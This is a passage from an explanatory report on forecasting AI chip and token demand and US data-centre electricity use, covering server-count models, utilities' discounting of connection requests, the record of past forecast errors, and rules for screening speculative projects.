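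Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to work at other times. Its token counts for peak hours therefore reflect its supply of chips more than its customers' demand. Off-peak counts are also a poor measure of demand, because they include people who would rather have worked at the peak.

The tenfold growth in recorded tokens could understate the growth in demand because of rationing. It could also overstate the growth in compute needed because of the shift to smaller models. Nobody knows whether these two errors cancel.

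Token counts can also include output that users didn't request. Google produces many of its tokens by adding AI summaries to search results, and users who didn't ask for these summaries might not pay for them. Demand depends on price, so forecasters should state the price they assume.

Price changes give a rough estimate of unmet demand, which the records leave out. If rents rise by 60% before demand falls to match supply, and the price elasticity of demand is 1, customers would have rented 1.6 times as many chips at the old price as were available. Providers could measure unmet demand more directly by logging the requests they refuse, but they would have to adjust for repeated attempts by the same user.

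### How forecasters treat what they leave out

Forecasters deal with omitted or uncertain factors in five main ways, and some are much easier to check later than others.

| Treatment | Example | Can anyone score it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Dean: the top two or three AI companies will each have 15–20% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 | Yes |
| Supply cap | Dean: packaging and memory limit the growth of chip production to 1.65-fold a year | Yes, and separately from the total |
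| Scenario | Dean: a leading company runs a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027 | Only if the scenario's assumptions come true |
| Sensitivity test | Epoch AI: capacity with three lengths of prompt | Only after someone measures the typical prompt |
| Stated exclusion | Epoch AI: no allowance for better serving efficiency | No, but later data can show how much it mattered |

A range is most useful for scoring if the forecaster attaches a probability to it. Even then, one result proves little, since a 90% range should miss one time in ten. Epoch's span of 0.5 to 20 billion tokens a second is a sensitivity test rather than a forecast range, because it gives the results of three assumptions without their probabilities.

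Dean also labelled the forecast's sections by how far to trust them. The sections on chip production and ownership are "uncertain but informed", while those on how companies will use their chips depend much more on the scenario. Readers can therefore judge the accuracy of the production and ownership forecasts even if AI progresses more slowly than *AI 2027* describes.

Supply caps can be badly wrong if the forecaster compares growth rates without checking for spare capacity. A teaching calculator from a Stanford course sets the growth of AI computing equal to that of its slowest-growing ingredient. Its default rates are 45% a year for chip production, 35% for networks, 28% for memory speed and 15% for energy, so it predicts 15% growth in supply. Epoch estimated 200% growth for 2025. Slow energy growth doesn't limit computing until spare energy runs out, and the memory figure measures improvement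 between chip generations and leaves out growth in the number of chips. The course calls the calculator a "pedagogical toy" and states that it treats the factors as independent, but that warning doesn't correct for spare energy or the growing number of chips.

Some of these forecasts will become easier to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents a tracker of the compute that five leading developers use, which is the data needed to check Dean's 15–20%. No such tracker exists for token demand at a fixed price and model size, so the forecast of a crunch will be harder to check than the forecast of the number of chips.

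## Forecasting data-centre electricity and the record so far

Electricity planners have forecast demand for decades, so their forecasts have a much longer track record than forecasts of chips or tokens. Planners have to commit money before they know which data centres will exist, because power infrastructure takes longer to build. A developer can build a data centre in two or three years, but a large gas power station takes about four and the average overhead transmission line more than ten, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*.

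Forecasters measure data-centre electricity in two units. Gigawatts (GW), each equal to 1,000 megawatts (MW), measure how fast equipment draws electricity at a given moment, which determines how many power stations and lines a region needs. Terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the total used over time. A constant draw of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh in a year.

### Counting equipment

One way to forecast the total is to count the servers, the computers that hold the chips. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, published the latest US count, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They take last year's servers, add new shipments and subtract those old enough to retire. Then, for each type of server,

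$$\text{energy per year} = \text{servers} \times \text{average power} \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \times \text{PUE}$$

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The US average was 1.45 in 2024, so cooling and other overheads added 45% to the computing equipment's use. The same formula applies to storage and network equipment.

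Average power is well below the figure on a server's label, because servers spend much of their time idle. If u is the share of time a server works,

$$\text{average power} = u\,P_{\text{working}} + (1-u)\,P_{\text{idle}}$$

A server that draws 5.6 kilowatts when working and 1.6 when idle averages 3.2 kilowatts if it works 40% of the time. At 20% it averages 2.4, so halving its working time cuts its electricity use by only a quarter.

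In 2024, Berkeley's researchers assumed that AI servers answering users' requests worked 40% of the time. Industry experts then told them the true figure was much lower, because operators buy enough servers for the busiest hours, and the new forecast uses about 20%. Nobody has published measurements that would settle the matter. The forecast puts idle power at 20% of a server's rated maximum, based on laboratory measurements, but some experts think it could reach 50% where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly.

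| Assumption | US data-centre electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Reference case | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 TWh |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh |
| Servers answering users work 30% of the time and idle at 30% of rated power | 782 TWh |
| All the low or all the high assumptions together | 521–843 TWh |

The largest single change comes from one of the inputs with the least data behind it. This matters to someone buying fuel, who needs to know whether the figure is 649 or 782 TWh, but it may not matter to someone sizing power lines, because both cases have the same servers and differ only in how hard those servers run.

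Shipments are uncertain too. Market analysts have cut their forecasts of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their revenue forecasts, because buyers are moving to fewer, more powerful chips. A forecaster who updated the number of chips but not the power draw of each would greatly underestimate electricity use. The International Energy Agency, using broadly the same method in early 2025, forecast about 430 TWh for 2030, a third below Berkeley's reference case. Smith and colleagues see the gap as a sign of how sensitive these forecasts are to shipments.

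### Adding up connection requests

A national equipment count doesn't show where a utility should build a substation, so utilities start from developers' requests to connect to the grid. These requests add up to far more capacity than anyone expects to be built. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2026) reports that Oncor, a single Texas utility, had more than 180 GW of requests from large customers in May 2026. Smith and colleagues estimate that all US data centres together would need about 148 GW of connection capacity in 2030.

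Forecasters deal with this by discounting. The California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026), a technical memo from April, sets out each step:

$$\text{expected peak} = \text{requested capacity} \times \text{share drawn} \times \text{chance of completion}$$

The share drawn is a data centre's highest actual demand divided by the capacity it asked for. The Commission uses 67% for every project. The chance of completion depends on how far a project has got, and the Commission uses higher chances for local power lines than for statewide planning.

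| Stage | Requested capacity | Chance, statewide | Chance, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | 5,086 MW | 70% | 100% |
| Active application | 9,587 MW | 33% | 50% |
| Inquiry | 8,604 MW | 0% | 10% |

For active applications, the statewide calculation is

$$9{,}587 \times 0.67 \times 0.33 \approx 2{,}120 \text{ MW}$$

With the local chance of 50%, it gives about 3,212 MW.

The full forecast makes an exception for Silicon Valley Power, a city utility with a long queue of technology companies. When one project there drops out, another soon takes its place, so the Commission counts all 1,038 MW of its requests as certain. Taking those out of the three groups leaves 4,442 MW of signed agreements and 9,391 MW of applications elsewhere:

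$$0.67 \times (0.70 \times 4{,}442 + 0.33 \times 9{,}391 + 1{,}038) \approx 4{,}855 \text{ MW}$$

California's data centres now have a combined peak of about 1,000 MW. Applying the local chances gives 7,381 MW, which is about 21% of what developers requested and exactly the growth the Commission forecasts by 2040.

A third adjustment affects only the timing. The Commission assumes that demand from a project with no credible schedule rises in a straight line over seven years, and that projects without a signed agreement won't start for three to five years.

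### How good the discount factors are

The 67% comes from Silicon Valley Power's experience, and the Commission describes it as the top of the range seen there. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) reports the same 67% as an average for PG&E, the utility with the most requests in California. If 67% is really the top of the range, the forecast is too high. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, found that among large projects due to connect in 2022–2024, data centres reached only about 50% of their requests. Using 50% in California would cut the 4,855 MW to about 3,620 MW. But some of the Texas sites may still have been filling up, since the Commission allows seven years for that.

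The chances of completion have weaker support. The Commission chose them after talking to utilities about past completions, withdrawals and duplicate requests, and it acknowledges that California has only a short record of large data centres. Raising only the chance for applications, from 33% to 50%, would add about 1,070 MW.

Multiplying by a chance of completion also gives an average, which may not match any possible outcome for a single site. A 600 MW application enters the statewide forecast as 133 MW, but the substation next to it will have to supply either about 400 MW or nothing. These differences partly cancel out across dozens of projects but not at a single substation, which is a good reason to use higher completion chances for local lines.

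Duplicate applications can inflate the total when planners add up several utilities' forecasts. Suppose a developer wants one 100 MW data centre and applies to four utilities, each equally likely to get it. If each utility assigns the project a seemingly cautious 33% chance, their forecasts add up to 132 MW, before any discount for the share of requested power the data centre would actually draw.

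The Commission's formula can also make the forecast too low, because it leaves out projects that nobody has requested yet. The forecast therefore levels off in the mid-2030s as the current queue runs out. The exception for Silicon Valley Power corrects this omission only for that utility.

The factor that converts peak demand into energy has the best support. Meter readings from a sample of Californian data centres show that average demand is 85–90% of the year's peak. Planners call this ratio a load factor, and it is easy to apply it to requested capacity by mistake. Average demand is about 58% of requested capacity on California's figures (0.67 × 0.87) and about 44% on ERCOT's. Smith and colleagues put it at around 50% nationally. Bessasparis and colleagues report that many planners assume more than 90%, which would overstate energy use by more than half on any of these figures.

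### Errors in both directions

The most expensive overestimate came in the 1970s. Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown by 7% a year for two decades, and forecasters assumed it would keep doubling every ten years. The Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear plants. Energy prices then rose sharply, demand fell far short of the forecasts, and the utility finished only one plant. In July 1983 it announced that it couldn't repay $2.25 billion of bonds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that some customers in the region still pay for the abandoned reactors.

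Overestimates can also persist for years without a disaster exposing them. In *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues compared Georgia Power's ten-year forecasts of peak demand with actual demand. The forecasts the utility filed from 2007 to 2016 were consistently too high. Those from 2017 on were much closer, but the 2023 forecast turned steeply upward again.

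Shehabi, Smith and colleagues at Berkeley made the opposite mistake in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2016), which estimated that US data centres used 70 TWh in 2014 and projected 73 TWh for 2020. They had good reasons to expect so little growth. Annual growth in server shipments had fallen from 15% to 3%, companies were moving work to large, efficient data centres, and electricity use had risen by only 4% in the previous four years.

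Eight years later, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) revised the estimates of past electricity use in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They now put use at about 60 TWh in 2014, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. The new estimates for 2018–2020 are higher than all of the 2016 scenarios, which had missed the rise of AI servers.

The 2016 projection also started too high, which hid its error in growth for a while. The team had counted too few servers in small data centres, where servers do less work and draw less power, and had extrapolated the power of a few very large servers to levels that no manufacturer reached. A straight line between the projection's figures of 70 and 73 TWh gives about 72 TWh for 2018, only 5% below the later estimate of 76. But that implied growth of 3% since 2014, when actual growth was about 27%.

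Extrapolating past growth would have been no safer. US data centres used about 61 TWh in 2006, and their electricity use had grown by nearly 90% between 2000 and 2005. Projecting that pace forward would have given about 170 TWh for 2014, almost three times the revised figure. Projecting recent growth forward from 2014 would have given a forecast that was much too low.

The 2024 forecast has done better so far, though its early figures were somewhat high. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the earlier range. They now expect 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the 325–580 TWh range in the 2024 forecast. This is a weak test because nobody meters the country's data centres as a group. The new estimate for 2024 comes from the same model as the forecast, with newer inputs, so comparing the two would not reveal a mistake they share. Forecasts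 of a utility's total peak demand can be tested more strictly, since utilities measure that demand directly.

Forecasts of peak demand have also risen very fast. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) added up the five-year growth that US utilities and grid operators expected:

| Year of forecast | Expected growth in summer peak over five years |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 GW |
| 2023 | 38 GW |
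| 2024 | 64 GW |
| 2025 | 166 GW |

John Wilson of Grid Strategies remembers thinking the 2023 figure was "huge", according to Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years*. Newer forecasts have since exceeded these figures, but that doesn't mean that demand has. The five-year period covered by the 2022 forecast doesn't end until 2027.

US electricity use rose by more than 4% between November 2022 and mid-2026, more than it had risen in the previous 15 years. That is a little over 1% a year. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) describes the 166 GW as a 20% rise in peak demand by 2030, or 3.7% a year. Peak demand and total use can grow at different rates, but the forecast still requires growth to become about three times as fast.

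### Are the forecasts inflated?

Data centres account for about 90 GW of the 166. One reason to think this is too high is that a place in a utility's queue is cheap, so developers apply in several territories and pick the one that can connect them soonest, as London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) explains. The paper quotes a former Google engineering director who estimated that requests were five to ten times the number of data centres actually being built. In 2024 Microsoft, itself a large customer, urged Georgia's regulator to base near-term approvals mainly on mature projects with firm commitments.

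London Economics adds that utilities have little reason to be sceptical. Regulators usually let a utility earn a return on what it builds, and customers bear most of the cost if the new equipment stands idle.

Its most distinctive argument compares forecast data-centre demand with chip supply. It added up regional demand forecasts, divided by the power each chip needs, and found that the United States would have to buy 90% of the world's additional chips from 2025 to 2030. The country's current share is below 50%. This check is useful because it doesn't rely on queue data, but chip supply and power per chip are both uncertain. The required share would fall to 50% if chip supply were 1.8 times the assumed level, or if each chip drew 1.8 times as much power. The market has since moved towards fewer chips that each use more power.

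Efficiency is the other main reason for doubt. In *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, a guide for regulators written with colleagues and the group GridLab, Koomey (2026) points out that the demand for computing and the electricity it takes are both uncertain, and warns of a tendency, documented over decades, to overestimate the energy that information technology uses. The history before 2014 supports this warning but the history since 2017 doesn't, and Koomey was one of the researchers behind the 2016 outlook. Smith and colleagues expect chips to keep getting more efficient but think growth in computing will outweigh the savings.

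Manickaraj and colleagues tried to measure how inflated utilities' forecasts are in the Southeast. They ran 100,000 simulations that started from 4.3 GW of data centres and drew growth rates at random from 15 published forecasts. The utilities' own forecasts, which reach 13 GW in 2030, were above the vast majority of the results. But the published forecasts are getting old, and most were national or global, while a region that attracts data centres could grow faster. In Smith and colleagues' newer reference case, national use grows about 2.8-fold from 2025 to 2030. At that rate the Southeast would reach about 12 GW, which makes the utilities' forecasts look only slightly high.

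Planners answer that a shortage can do more harm than spare capacity. In August 2020, a heatwave pushed California's electricity demand above planning targets. This and other problems led grid operators to order power cuts that affected nearly half a million people. Planners fear a similar shortage, though data centres didn't cause this one.

A standard rule for decisions of this kind makes the argument more precise. If being one megawatt short costs c_s and having one megawatt too many costs c_e, the cheapest plan is to build enough that demand stays within capacity with probability

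$$\frac{c_s}{c_s + c_e}$$

If a shortage costs three times as much as an equal surplus, planners should build for a level that they expect demand to exceed only a quarter of the time. A plan can therefore sit well above the most likely outcome even if the forecast behind it is unbiased. But if planners present that higher figure as the forecast and someone else adds a further margin, the risk of a shortage is counted twice. California avoids this by publishing separate forecasts for the state and for local lines.

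Under the same rule, a utility that passes the cost of idle equipment on to its customers will treat c_e as small and build for nearly the highest demand it considers possible. Its customers would choose a lower figure because they pay for the equipment that sits idle.

Most people on both sides have a stake in the outcome. The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned London Economics' analysis, and NVIDIA paid for an earlier guide that Koomey co-wrote, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025). Grid Strategies, which takes a position in between, thinks utilities have overstated data-centre demand by roughly 25 GW. Wilson told Utility Dive that significant growth will probably arrive but that some forecasts assume "unrealistically high load factors". Subtracting 25 GW from 166 GW leaves 141 GW, more than twice the forecast of a year earlier.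 The correction matters a great deal to a utility deciding on its last few power stations, but even the lower forecast means the country needs more of them.

### Screening out speculative projects

Some utilities have tried to improve their forecasts by making requests for power more expensive. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved new terms for data centres served by AEP Ohio. Developers must show that they can finance a project, pay non-refundable study fees, and pay for 85% of the electricity they requested for 12 years, whether or not they use it. Within months, requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW.

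*Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, by the clean-energy non-profit RMI, found that AEP Ohio's forecast of demand in 2030 fell by about a third after the new terms took effect. Indiana Michigan Power's forecast fell by about half after it adopted similar terms. The reduced forecasts were still large, at 7.6 GW for AEP Ohio (73% of its historic peak) and 3.2 GW for Indiana Michigan Power (66%).

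These forecasts are smaller, but nobody can say whether they are more accurate until 2030. Some of the projects that left Ohio may have been duplicates that nobody would have built. Others may have moved to a state with easier terms, in which case the local forecast improved but the national total didn't change. Projects with signed contracts may also use less than their full capacity. AEP Ohio has 17.8 GW of data centres under contract through 2035, which would draw about 9 GW if they used the same share of their capacity as those in Texas.

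ERCOT has gone furthest in checking forecasts against outcomes. Besides the 50% shortfall, it found that large projects connected about 220 days late on average. It now assumes a 180-day delay and halves contracted requests, and its adjusted 2030 forecast includes only 37% of the demand customers requested. RMI presents this as an example of how back-testing improves accuracy. So far, though, ERCOT has only used old projects to calibrate its adjustments. It can validate them when a new group of projects connects, and that test will be more informative if ERCOT also records what its old method would have predicted for those projects.

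Other planners are applying stricter entry rules. PJM, a regional grid operator, now counts a project due within three years only if it has a firm commitment, such as a service contract or construction under way, and discounts later projects that haven't reached certain milestones. These rules can change a forecast greatly, as Georgia Power's queue shows. The queue shrank by 6 GW in one quarter of 2025, but by May 2026 it held more than 68 GW of potential demand, about four times the utility's historic peak. More than 60 GW of that had no binding commitment, so a rule that counts only committed projects would exclude it, including any projects that developers go on to build.

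Fees and entry rules don't show whether a project is waiting in two queues. Pennsylvania has passed a law that gives its regulator access to utilities' contracts with large customers and has it coordinate with PJM and other states, so they can look for duplicates.
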